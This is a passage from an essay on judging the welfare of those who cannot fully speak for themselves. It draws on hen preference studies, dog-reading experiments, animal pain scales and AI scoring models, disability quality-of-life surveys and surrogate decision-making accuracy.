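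Housing for hens raises this problem on a large scale. *Welfare of laying hens in cages and alternative systems* (Appleby and Hughes, 1991) concludes that no system then available was ideal. Hens outside conventional cages have more freedom to move and behave normally, but they are often at greater risk of disease, aggression from dominant birds and cannibalism. A farmer with good records can take into account the chance that a flockmate will peck a hen to death months after she steps into a run, which the hen herself cannot do.

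That does not give the farmer a reason to put the hen back in the cage. Appleby and Hughes think that conventional cages are worse for welfare overall than well-run alternatives, and they recommend combining the small groups found in cages with the freedom and variety of other systems. Nicol reports that changes in rearing, diet, housing design and breeding are slowly reducing injurious pecking and broken bones in cage-free flocks. People are using instrumental knowledge to make what the hens choose less dangerous, much as a supporter helps a person who keeps the power to decide. Where this is possible, it seems a better use of the human's longer view than overruling the hen. The owner can't make chocolate safer in this way, so the owner should take it away.

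### Checking choices against health and mood

An animal's choice can mislead, so researchers check it against the animal's behavior and physical condition. Nicol and her colleagues found that hens in environments they preferred were calmer when handled, preened more, shook their heads less, and had lower levels of physiological stress and drier droppings. These links are useful on farms, where people can inspect droppings but can't run a choice test on every bird.

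Depriving animals of something can also reveal that they want it. Nicol kept hens for one or two months in cages where they could not stretch or flap properly, and on release they moved far more than usual. This suggests that their desire to stretch had been building up, as hunger does, which counts against the view that they had adapted to the cages.

Paul, Edgar and colleagues at Bristol (2018), in *Examining affective structure in chickens*, used a different method, which doesn't rely on what a hen does in the moment. They exposed hens to something unpleasant in a particular place and later checked whether the hens avoided that place. Hens came to avoid places where they had received puffs of air or sprays of water, but not places where they had met a robotic snake or heard other chickens' alarm calls. Many people would probably have guessed that the snake was the worst. The snake may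 still have frightened the hens at the time, since a brief fright might not put a hen off the place where it happened.

Other tests try to measure an animal's mood. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004), in *Cognitive bias and affective state*, borrowed the idea that unhappy people tend to expect the worst. They taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another, because pressing it then set off an unpleasant noise. Some of the rats then lived in unpredictable conditions, with small nuisances such as damp bedding or a tilted cage. Finally, the researchers played tones between the two. When a tone was close to the one that meant food, rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever and pressed it less often, as though they were less hopeful about what would happen.

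This is called a judgment-bias test. *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions made more optimistic judgments on average, but the effect was small when the analysis included every tone or other cue. It was larger when the analysis left out the cues whose meaning the animals had already learnt, which makes sense because optimism should have little effect on how animals respond to those cues. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) analysed 20 papers in which researchers had given animals drugs that change people's moods. The drugs generally shifted judgments in the expected direction, though the results varied with the type of drug and the dose.

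These analyses suggest that the test measures something real but is too weak to tell an owner how a particular dog is feeling. The evidence for the test also depends on human judgment. Lagisz and colleagues had to treat some conditions as better than others, and they usually relied on the original researchers' decisions about which were better. Those decisions were probably right in most cases, such as when damp bedding was counted as worse for rats. But the Brambell Committee relied on the same kind of judgment when it ruled out hexagonal wire.

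The animal's own preference would be a better standard, and Nicol describes an attempt to use it. Some hens were consistently more optimistic than others, but their optimism was not strongly linked to whether they lived in an environment they preferred. Living in a less preferred environment did make their outlook less stable. Nicol regards preference as the gold standard because "only a hen can tell us what really matters". Choices are currently more consistent than measures of mood and agree with more of the other signs, though a hedonist could reply that a good measure of mood would be closer to what matters than a choice is.

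### How well people read a dog

Most people who decide for animals look at the animal and never run an experiment. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa relied on people's ability to read animals this way when they said anyone could see that Sparky was enjoying the beach. People tend to be confident that they can read dogs.

Many owners say that their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong, with its head down, its ears back and its eyes turned away. Alexandra Horowitz tested this in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009). She had owners tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. Some of the dogs ate it, but the returning owners were not always told the truth about what their dog had done. Owners who believed that their dog had disobeyed scolded it.

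Disobedient dogs did not show the guilty look more than obedient dogs, as would be expected if the look showed guilt. Dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a greater effect on dogs that had done nothing wrong. Dogs may still feel guilt, but an owner who takes the look as a confession is probably seeing the dog's reaction to the owner. An owner who thinks the dog knows what it did may feel justified in punishing it further.

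People also read a dog's feelings from things around it. For *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) filmed a dog in pleasant situations, such as seeing its lead, and unpleasant ones, such as meeting a vacuum cleaner. They edited some of the films so that the dog seemed to be reacting to something else. Viewers judged the dog's feelings much more by the apparent situation than by its behaviour. They said it was upset when it seemed to be reacting to the vacuum cleaner, and happy when the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to the lead.

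If you know nothing else about a dog, relying on the situation is reasonable, because most dogs like walks and many dislike vacuum cleaners. But it makes people worst at recognising the unusual dog, which is when looking at the dog itself would be most useful. Sparky's friends may have known he was happy mainly from seeing him on a beach with a tennis ball. Even if he had hated the sea, they might have described the same bounding about as excitement.

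Experience helps people recognise some emotions in dogs. In *Human perception of fear in dogs varies according to experience with dogs*, Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012) showed videos of dogs to 2,163 people. The chance of recognising a frightened dog was about 30 per cent for people who had never lived with one and over 70 per cent for people who worked with dogs. Nearly everyone recognised the happy dogs. The people who had never lived with a dog were presumably no less intelligent than the professionals, but they lacked practice, including the habit of looking at the ears. However, a panel of dog professionals had decided in advance which dogs were frightened, so the study shows that practice makes people agree with experts but doesn't test whether the experts were right.

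Hens, like humans, can misread others by relying on their own experience. Nicol describes an experiment in which hens and their chicks learnt separately that food of one colour was pleasant and food of another was bitter. Some chicks learnt the same rule as their mother and others learnt the opposite. Hens stayed calm while watching chicks that shared their rule. When a hen saw chicks with the opposite rule apparently eating the colour she had found bitter, she became agitated, called more and scratched at the ground, even though those chicks had learnt that this food was pleasant. The chicks behaved the same way in both groups, so she was reacting only to what she knew.

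### Pain scales and the machines that use them

Pain is easier to study than guilt, because researchers often know when it is likely to occur. *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (Langford, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) introduced a scale that directs observers to features such as narrowed eyes and the position of the ears and whiskers. Similar scales now exist for many species. *Facial expressions of pain in cats* (Evangelista, Watanabe and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Feline Grimace Scale, in which an observer scores a cat's ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position from 0 to 2 each. A total of 4 out of 10 suggests that the cat needs a painkiller.

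These scales may help with the problem that Molinaro and Wynne identified, because they make people look at the animal. They also give a computer definite scores to learn to predict. Steagall, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) trained models on 3,447 images of cats' faces, marked with 37 points such as the corners of the eyes and the tips of the ears. Their best model predicted the scores with 95.5 per cent accuracy, as they report in *Fully automated deep learning models with smartphone applicability for prediction of pain using the Feline Grimace Scale*.

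Feighelstein, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison between AI and human expert performance in acute pain assessment in sheep*, compared an AI system with four veterinary experts, using recordings of 48 sheep before and after surgery. The AI was significantly better than the experts at telling the before and after recordings apart when both used only the sheep's faces. The experts did about as well as the AI when they used a scale based on the sheep's wider behaviour.

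So a machine can already outperform experts at one kind of reading. What that shows about pain depends on what the researchers compared its answers with:

- **Human scores.** An accuracy of 95.5 per cent on the Feline Grimace Scale means that the machine nearly always agrees with people who use the scale. If some cats hide their pain so well that people miss it, a machine that copies those people will miss it too.
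- **What happened to the animal.** The sheep system had to tell whether a recording came from before or after surgery, so it could do better than the experts. But a sheep that has just had surgery may also be drowsy from the anaesthetic or disturbed by its surroundings, and the machine might have learnt to recognise some of that.
- **The effect of painkillers.** If a score falls after the animal receives a painkiller, it is more likely to be measuring pain. Evangelista and colleagues found this with their scale for cats. The check works less well with drugs that also make an animal sleepy, because those could relax its face without relieving much pain.

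None of these standards relies on what the animal itself would do about the pain. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (2000), Danbury, Weeks and colleagues offered lame and healthy chickens two feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the medicated feed than healthy ones, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of medicated feed in its diet. The birds presumably didn't know what a painkiller was, but they could learn which feed left them feeling better.

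A machine that scores pain in chickens could be tested in the same way. Lame birds with higher scores should generally eat more of the medicated feed. If they did, this would be evidence for the scores that did not come from a human's opinion of a chicken's face. Someone would still have to decide how much of the drug to put in the feed, because painkillers of this type can damage the stomach and kidneys, and a chicken can't know that.

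## Surveys comparing disabled people's reports with outsiders' estimates

Most surveys that compare disabled people's accounts of their lives with outsiders' estimates cover people with physical disabilities or chronic illnesses. These people reason as well as anyone else, so the surveys test whether outsiders can judge how well a life is going without having lived it, not how a gap in intelligence affects that judgment. Many of the outsiders are doctors and nurses, who know far more about these conditions than most patients do, so the surveys are a fairly direct test of Veatch's claim that medical training gives no special insight into what is good for a patient.

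Such estimates affect decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry mentions a person considering risky surgery to restore a function lost in an accident, a couple deciding whether to continue a pregnancy after a genetic diagnosis, and officials who may divert scarce resources from people they expect to have a poor quality of life.

### What American doctors think

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising American doctors in seven specialties for *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*. They asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability generally compares with that of people without disability. Of the doctors, 82.4 per cent answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

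Familiarity with disability made little difference. Among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or in their family, 84.0 per cent gave one of these answers, against 81.7 per cent of the rest. Doctors who had graduated at least twenty years earlier answered much like recent graduates. Experience may not correct the mistake, or the answer may be less mistaken than it looks. The survey included no patients, and a doctor who thinks that disabled people are on average a little worse off could be right. The question also covered every kind of disability, from deafness to serious mental illness.

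Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent reported a good or excellent quality of life, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Both good and poor ratings seemed to depend on whether people had a balance between body, mind and spirit and good relationships with others.

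The finding is less dramatic than the word "paradox" suggests. Nearly half of these people did not report a good or excellent quality of life, so a doctor who expects a lower average could accept the result. But a doctor who assumes that a particular patient has a poor quality of life would often be wrong. Iezzoni and colleagues consider the idea of a paradox somewhat outdated, because it assumes that people without disabilities have the authority to define a good life.

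They also describe mistakes that are easier to identify, and that doctors could have avoided by asking their patients. Some doctors do not discuss contraception with disabled women because they wrongly assume that these women are not sexually active. Others assume that a disabled woman with early breast cancer will care little about her appearance and so prefer to have the whole breast removed. These doctors misjudge what their patients want, but doctors also make medical errors. Some believe that no patient with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, and so refuse a local anaesthetic for a skin biopsy on the leg, which leaves some patients in excruciating pain.

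### Where "18 per cent" and "92 per cent" come from

Writers on disability often quote a much starker contrast, in which only 18 per cent of clinicians imagine they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of people who have one say they are. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester (2024) credits both figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, describes the 18 per cent as physicians, and says that the 82.4 per cent were talking about spinal cord injury.

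Both figures about being glad to be alive come from a survey by Gerhart and colleagues, *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), not from Iezzoni and colleagues, who cite it for a different point. The survey compared answers from 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres with earlier answers from 128 people with high-level spinal cord injuries. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a list compiled with the campaign group Not Dead Yet, correctly credits Gerhart with the similar finding that 86 per cent of the injured group rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 per cent of the staff expected that they would. Fiester's version makes a thirty-year-old survey of mixed staff at three hospitals look like recent national evidence about doctors.

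The original comparison is also limited because it could include only people who had survived and were willing to answer questions. But missing people could explain the whole gap between 92 per cent and 18 per cent only if there were about four of them for every person in the group and none were glad to be alive.

The staff's expectations might also affect whether such people survive. In the same survey, 41 per cent thought that efforts to resuscitate people with severe spinal injuries were too aggressive, and 28 per cent thought that a patient's future quality of life should influence which treatments they receive. If they had such an injury themselves, 22 per cent would want nothing done to save them and another 23 per cent would want only pain relief. In a later account, Gerhart and Corbet add that only 22 per cent would want every treatment necessary for survival. A nurse who follows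 the golden rule could therefore let someone die who would have been glad to live.

### Why outsiders misjudge

Someone who imagines becoming paralysed will probably think about the accident and the things they could no longer do. They may overlook everything that would stay the same, such as their friends and favourite programmes, and may not expect to get used to the change, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation.

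But the gap could also arise because patients exaggerate how happy they are. They may want to reassure the people who care for them or avoid seeming to complain, or they may remember the good moments better than the bad. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to separate these explanations by recording moods as they happened. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that prompted them at random times to rate their mood at that moment, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Participants also estimated their usual mood and imagined what it would be in other circumstances.

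| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week, made beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The patients' recorded moods were not significantly lower than the healthy people's, and their own estimates were fairly accurate. Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but the patients found it pleasant. Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so happier patients might have been more likely to volunteer. However, most of those who declined but received a short questionnaire answered it, and they reported an average mood of 0.74.

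The patients also overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never been ill. They estimated 1.16, but the healthy people recorded only 0.83. The patients knew what their own lives were like but misjudged life without the illness. Mill's pig has the same limitation, and so does the human who judges the pig. A patient's report is good evidence about how dialysis feels but weaker evidence about what a cure would add.

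Newborns cannot give reports, so others have to estimate the value of the lives they might have. In *Differences in Preferences for Neonatal Outcomes* (1999), Saroj Saigal and colleagues interviewed 742 people about several imaginary children with health problems common after very premature birth. They used the standard gamble, in which a person compares living in some state of health with a gamble that gives perfect health with probability p and death otherwise. If the person finds the two equally attractive at p = 0.7, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1.

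The participants included 100 doctors who specialise in newborns, 103 neonatal nurses, 264 adolescents and 275 of their parents. About half of the adolescents had an extremely low birth weight. Among the doctors and nurses, 64 per cent rated at least one health state as worse than death, compared with 45 per cent of the parents. The doctors and nurses also valued the states lower than the adolescents did, and the gaps were widest for the two most severe disabilities.

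Living with a disabled child cannot fully explain the difference, because parents whose babies were born at full term also gave higher values than the professionals. Perhaps professionals see these children mainly when they are most ill, and rarely at age twelve. The study shows that two groups who advise on the same baby may start from different values, and that the medical professionals tend to hold the more pessimistic ones. It does not show that the parents were right, because all the states were imaginary and most of the people rating them had probably never lived in them.

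Some of the error seems to come from missing information, which is easy to supply. In *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment*, Bray, Edwards and colleagues (2019) asked 151 students to rate imaginary impairments from 0 to 100. The students rated even severe impairments between 47 and 56 when the description included an adaptation such as a mobility aid, and moderate impairments between 39 and 54 when it didn't. Students can evidently take wheelchairs and hearing aids into account when someone mentions them. Getting used to a condition may be harder to imagine, since the dialysis patients had got used to theirs and still underestimated how much they had done so.

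Outsiders sometimes underestimate how bad a condition is. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) suspected that this would happen with conditions nobody can see. For pain, the usual pattern did reverse, and people who had it valued life with it less than people who did not. An outsider might therefore pity a cheerful wheelchair user but underestimate how much a colleague suffers from constant back pain.

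Outsiders may also misjudge how much different parts of a life matter. In *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions*, Crocker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021) asked Australians to rank twelve things by their importance to quality of life. Those without a disability put vision fourth and self-care seventh. A second sample, of disabled people and carers answering for disabled people, put self-care third and vision tenth. Health economists usually score treatments by the preferences of the general public, most of whom are not disabled. A health service could therefore measure a treatment's outcomes accurately and still spend its money on outcomes that matter less to disabled patients.

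### Reasons not to treat the reports as final

The most philosophical objection is that disabled people's satisfaction might show only that they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Their preferences would then be adaptive, meaning formed by adjusting to limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Crisp's monk, content with the only life he knows, is a similar case.

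How serious this is depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, someone who has adapted and now feels happy really is happy, however that came about. A desire theorist has to decide whether desires formed in this way count. An objective-list theorist can say that a contented person still lacks something valuable. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss the related question of whether public policy should aim at what people choose or at how they feel. Adaptation can make the two differ. For example, a dialysis patient may be in a good mood most of the day and still be willing to give up a great deal for a working kidney.

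Two people can also use the same words on a rating scale for different feelings. A dialysis patient might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person who felt the same would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted that it explained their result, because earlier work had found a larger gap between patients and outsiders when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. *It must be awful for them* (2006) points out that the same condition can be mild or severe, and that patients may see a greater difference between mild and severe cases than outsiders do. If so, it is too simple to say that patients overvalue their condition or that outsiders undervalue it.

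**Lasting unhappiness.** In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published stronger evidence that people do not fully adapt to disability. He used German and British surveys of the same people year after year, and followed 679 people in one of them from about seven years before they became disabled to about seven years after. Their satisfaction with life fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2007), Oswald and Powdthavee found more recovery, about 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability.

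These studies compare people with their earlier selves, which Riis and colleagues could not do. They are evidence against any claim that disability usually makes no difference to life satisfaction. The drops in life satisfaction that Lucas found ranged from 0.4 to about 1.3 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. The healthy people in the dialysis study expected their mood to drop from 0.67 to −0.38, which is a little over two standard deviations of the moods recorded in that study. The comparison is crude, since mood and life satisfaction differ and dialysis is only one condition. But it suggests that outsiders may be right that becoming disabled tends to make people less happy, but overestimate how much.

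Mill would prefer judges who have experienced both conditions. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 patients who had been given a colostomy, 100 of whom had later had it reversed. A colostomy is an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. The researchers asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living with a colostomy. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with a colostomy rates life with one at 0.8 of the value of healthy life.

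Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as 567 members of the public did. Mill's test seems to favor the outsiders' estimates, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients misremembered their experience and reconstructed it from a general belief that colostomies must have made them miserable.

Another possibility is that the former patients remembered correctly. Their colostomies were reversible. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people adapted to a permanent colostomy but not to a temporary one. Someone waiting for an operation to restore normal life may have less reason to get used to the bag. The two groups may therefore have had different experiences of the same condition, so that neither could speak for the other. Mill's test assumes that a judge who has lived a life has experienced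 it in the relevant way.

Hope may also inflate reports. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic* cites an earlier study in which 86.9 per cent of people with spinal cord injuries still hoped for a full recovery, and those who hoped tended to report more satisfaction. Only a quarter thought their injury was likely to be permanent. Those who were wrong about their prognosis may have been satisfied partly because of a false belief. An informed-desire theorist would want to know how they would feel about their lives after learning the truth. The colostomy study suggests that some of them might eventually feel better.

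### Replies from disabled philosophers

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, accepts that people sometimes adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, but she denies that this is a reason to discount disabled people's testimony in general. We need an independent reason to think a person's circumstances are bad before we can distrust their preferences as adaptive. If the only reason is that most people would hate to be disabled, the argument is circular. One could use the same argument to dismiss gay people who say they are happy to be gay.

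In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes defends what she calls a mere-difference view of physical disability. On this view, being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off, though it may deprive them of particular goods and may be bad for some people. Men, for example, cannot bear children, but few people conclude that this makes men's lives go badly. Barnes also thinks that much of the harm comes from prejudice and from buildings and jobs designed for other bodies.

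Lucas's results are an obvious problem for her view. She can reply that losing an ability is different from never having had it, because someone who becomes disabled at forty has to give up plans and learn new skills, while someone born disabled does not. But the difficulty of adjusting should ease over time, and Lucas found little recovery over seven years. Continuing discrimination or lower income could explain this even if disability is not bad in itself, but the fall in satisfaction alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

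Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo take a position between Barnes and her critics in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017). They reject the common assumption that disability is typically bad for people. They think most disabilities are neutral in the sense that having one is not in itself bad for a person, but they also think the effects of a disability on a person's life vary too much for simple generalisations. For example, the same impairment might end a violinist's career and hardly affect an accountant.

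The surveys fit this view fairly well, since pain, dialysis and colostomies produce different patterns. The view also explains why medical knowledge is of limited help. A doctor can predict a good deal about a patient's body from a diagnosis, but she can't say much about how the patient's life is going until she knows about their work, home, friends and plans, most of which the patient can tell her about.

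### People who report little or nothing

People with intellectual disabilities provide a closer test of how a gap in reasoning affects outsiders' estimates, but there is far less evidence about them. Matsumoto, Cardilli-Dias and Molini-Avejonas (2024), in *Quality of life in the people with disability*, gave a questionnaire to 51 Brazilian adults with intellectual disabilities and a matching one to 31 caregivers. The two groups agreed about physical quality of life, but their ratings differed significantly on psychological, social and environmental questions. The disabled adults gave their lowest scores to questions about discrimination, and the caregivers to questions about autonomy.

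This pattern makes sense if caregivers are best at judging what they can see. A carer can notice that someone sleeps badly or has trouble walking, but she may never hear about an insult on the bus. But the study is very small and does not show which group was right. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, so their answers may be inaccurate too. No one compared more intelligent caregivers with less intelligent ones, the comparison Cofnas's argument requires.

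Even this check is impossible when the person cannot answer at all. In the survey by Crocker and colleagues, 202 carers answered for people who could not respond themselves. The researchers combined the carers' rankings with those of 208 disabled people who did respond, because the average rankings within the combined group were highly consistent. But an average over hundreds of people can be very consistent even when individuals disagree a great deal, and nobody could ask the people concerned whether their own carers had guessed correctly. Researchers can make that check in studies where surrogates predict a patient's treatment choices, because the patient can still answer.

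Fiester describes a case in which a doctor relied on a theory instead. A 21-year-old man with a profound cognitive disability had a brain mass, and his mother wanted surgeons to remove it. They would have operated on a man of the same age without the disability. One doctor argued that the patient could not understand or appreciate the value of continuing to exist, so surgery would not benefit him "in any meaningful way". This argument closely resembles Rollin's about animals and has the same weakness, since the man may enjoy years he cannot foresee.

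Families can misjudge such people too. In another of Fiester's cases, the family of Mr J, an 82-year-old with advanced dementia, firmly believed that he was not in pain and refused painkillers on his behalf. Palliative care specialists saw him moaning and grimacing and concluded that he was. His family had known him for decades, but the specialists seem more likely to be right about his pain because they had probably seen far more people in pain who could not say so. Their experience would not have told them whether Mr J would have wanted to go on living, but his family might have known.

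Kittay's dispute with the philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan is partly about this kind of knowledge. Singer and McMahan hold that a being's moral status depends on its own psychological capacities, whatever its species. They infer that if a human's capacities are no greater than a dog's or a pig's, those capacities don't give the human a higher status. That claim is about moral worth, not well-being, but McMahan also made factual claims. He wrote in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that people with the most profound cognitive impairments are incapable of deep relationships, achievement or the higher aesthetic pleasures.

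Kittay based her reply on her experience with her daughter Sesha, who does not speak and needs help with almost everything. Sesha loves music, including Beethoven, and has close, affectionate relationships with the people around her. Kittay asked philosophers to know the people they use as examples and to recognise what they do not know about them. She thinks people who live with and care for someone like Sesha learn to notice responses a stranger would miss.

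McMahan could answer that he meant only people, however few, who really lack these capacities, and that Sesha is not one of them. This would protect his argument about moral status, but it would not help a doctor who has to decide whether a particular patient fits the description, probably after a short meeting in an unfamiliar room.

A sceptic might also say that a loving parent can see joy in a reflex, just as owners see guilt in a dog's lowered head. Kittay's closeness to Sesha gives her far more evidence than a visitor has, but also a strong wish to interpret it hopefully. Some of her claims could be tested without relying on her interpretation or on speech. If someone like Sesha could work a switch that played music, and used it more for Beethoven than for noise, a stranger would have good reason to believe she enjoys Beethoven. If she did not use the switch, the result would be harder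 to interpret, because she might not have understood what it did.

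## Tests of predicting what another person would choose

When a patient cannot communicate, nobody can check a relative's guess about what the patient would want. So researchers test the relatives of people who can still answer. They ask someone to imagine an illness, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma on a ventilator, and to say whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. Then the researchers ask a spouse, child or friend who has not heard the answer to predict it.

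These tests have a clearer standard than the surveys about disability, because each prediction can be checked against the person's own answer. But they measure knowledge of what someone would choose, which may differ from what would be good for them. They also provide little direct evidence about a gap in intelligence, since the people making the choices are competent adults and their surrogates are usually no more intelligent.

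### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, which together included 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed.

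Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates. Doctors know far more about comas and ventilators than most families do, so this fits Veatch's doubts about medical training. But the doctors had presumably spent much less time with the patients, which could also explain their lower accuracy.

The review also found that surrogates did no better when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) collected studies that included at least one scenario involving dementia or another cognitive impairment. Accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Results on whether discussion helps are mixed. In one of the collected studies (Sulmasy and colleagues, 1998), the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life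 care with the surrogate in detail. A larger study from 2009 found no benefit from informal conversations. Perhaps many conversations are too general to help. For example, a father who tells his daughter that he does not want to be "kept going by machines" has not told her whether he would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

The 1998 study offers a little evidence on Cofnas's claim that more able people judge other people's interests better. Surrogates who had finished high school had 1.5 times the odds of being right of those who had not. But schooling is a rough measure of reasoning, and the patient's schooling made slightly more difference than the surrogate's, so part of the effect may come from how clearly patients explained themselves. Surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatment had only about 0.41 times the odds of being right of other surrogates. They probably knew more about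 the treatment, but they may have been thinking about what they had seen happen to somebody else.

Couples tend to overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes "rather" or "very" well, but the share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 per cent, depending on the question. The confident people were still more accurate than the rest.

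In the same study, respondents were better at judging what their partner cared about than how much. They rated how important eleven things, such as being free of pain or not dying alone, were to their partner. On average, they gave the exact rating for 5.1 of the eleven, but for 8.6 they knew whether their partner considered the thing important at all. Knowing whether something is important may be enough when only one thing is at stake. But a husband who knows only that his wife wants both to be free of pain and to stay alert cannot tell whether she would accept a drug that relieves pain but makes her drowsy.

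### Why agreement can flatter

A surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the patient if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked 200 people in an American emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, what they would want if they had one. They asked the same questions of a companion whom each person had chosen as surrogate. The pairs agreed 76.5 per cent of the time across four decisions.

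The first decision was whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug or have no treatment. Of the 200 patients, 195 chose the drug, and so did 195 of the surrogates. Patients and their surrogates agreed in 96 per cent of cases, but guessing that every patient would accept the drug would have been right in 97.5 per cent. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each group says yes:

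kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first decision, chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The table compares the surrogates' results with those of a rule that always predicts the patients' most common answer.

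| Decision | Surrogates correct | Always giving the commoner answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| The drug or a trial that adapts to its results | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The simple rule outperforms the surrogates every time. Bryant and colleagues think kappa is too harsh when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer AC1, which is 0.96 for the first decision and 0.63 for the third. AC1 is a fair measure of how often a surrogate's decision would match the patient's, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the surrogate knows this particular patient. There was a similar problem when people judged a dog by the vacuum cleaner in front of it rather than by the dog itself.

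The surrogates had some sense of when they were guessing, since their average certainty was lowest for the last decision. But between the first decision and the last, it fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while their accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 49 per cent.

### Surrogates who consult themselves

Meier and colleagues report that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. This makes some sense if you know little else about someone, because your own preferences are some evidence of other people's. But it does worse than predicting the majority choice. Suppose 80 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, and every surrogate simply gives their own answer. If surrogates and patients are paired at random, they will agree in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of cases, while a rule that always predicted refusal would be right in 80 per cent. The match with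 the review's 68 per cent is a coincidence, but the example shows that surrogates could reach a figure of that size without knowing anything about the individual patient.

Experiments suggest that people often project their own preferences onto patients. In Nicholas, Langa and colleagues' *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, respondents who faced a patient with unclear wishes were more likely to choose the treatment they would have wanted themselves. A larger experiment, also led by Lauren Hersch Nicholas, followed in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that nearly 6,000 American adults read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. Each respondent considered one patient with dementia and one without. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment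 in 21.5 per cent of the cases with dementia and 39.8 per cent of those without. People who would want such treatment themselves endorsed it more often.

That gap need not be a mistake. Many people would not want doctors to prolong their lives if they had dementia, so a respondent who knew nothing else about the patient might reasonably expect a refusal. The results for patients who had left written instructions are more troubling. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives these figures for how often respondents recommended treatment:

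| What the patient's advance directive asked for | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

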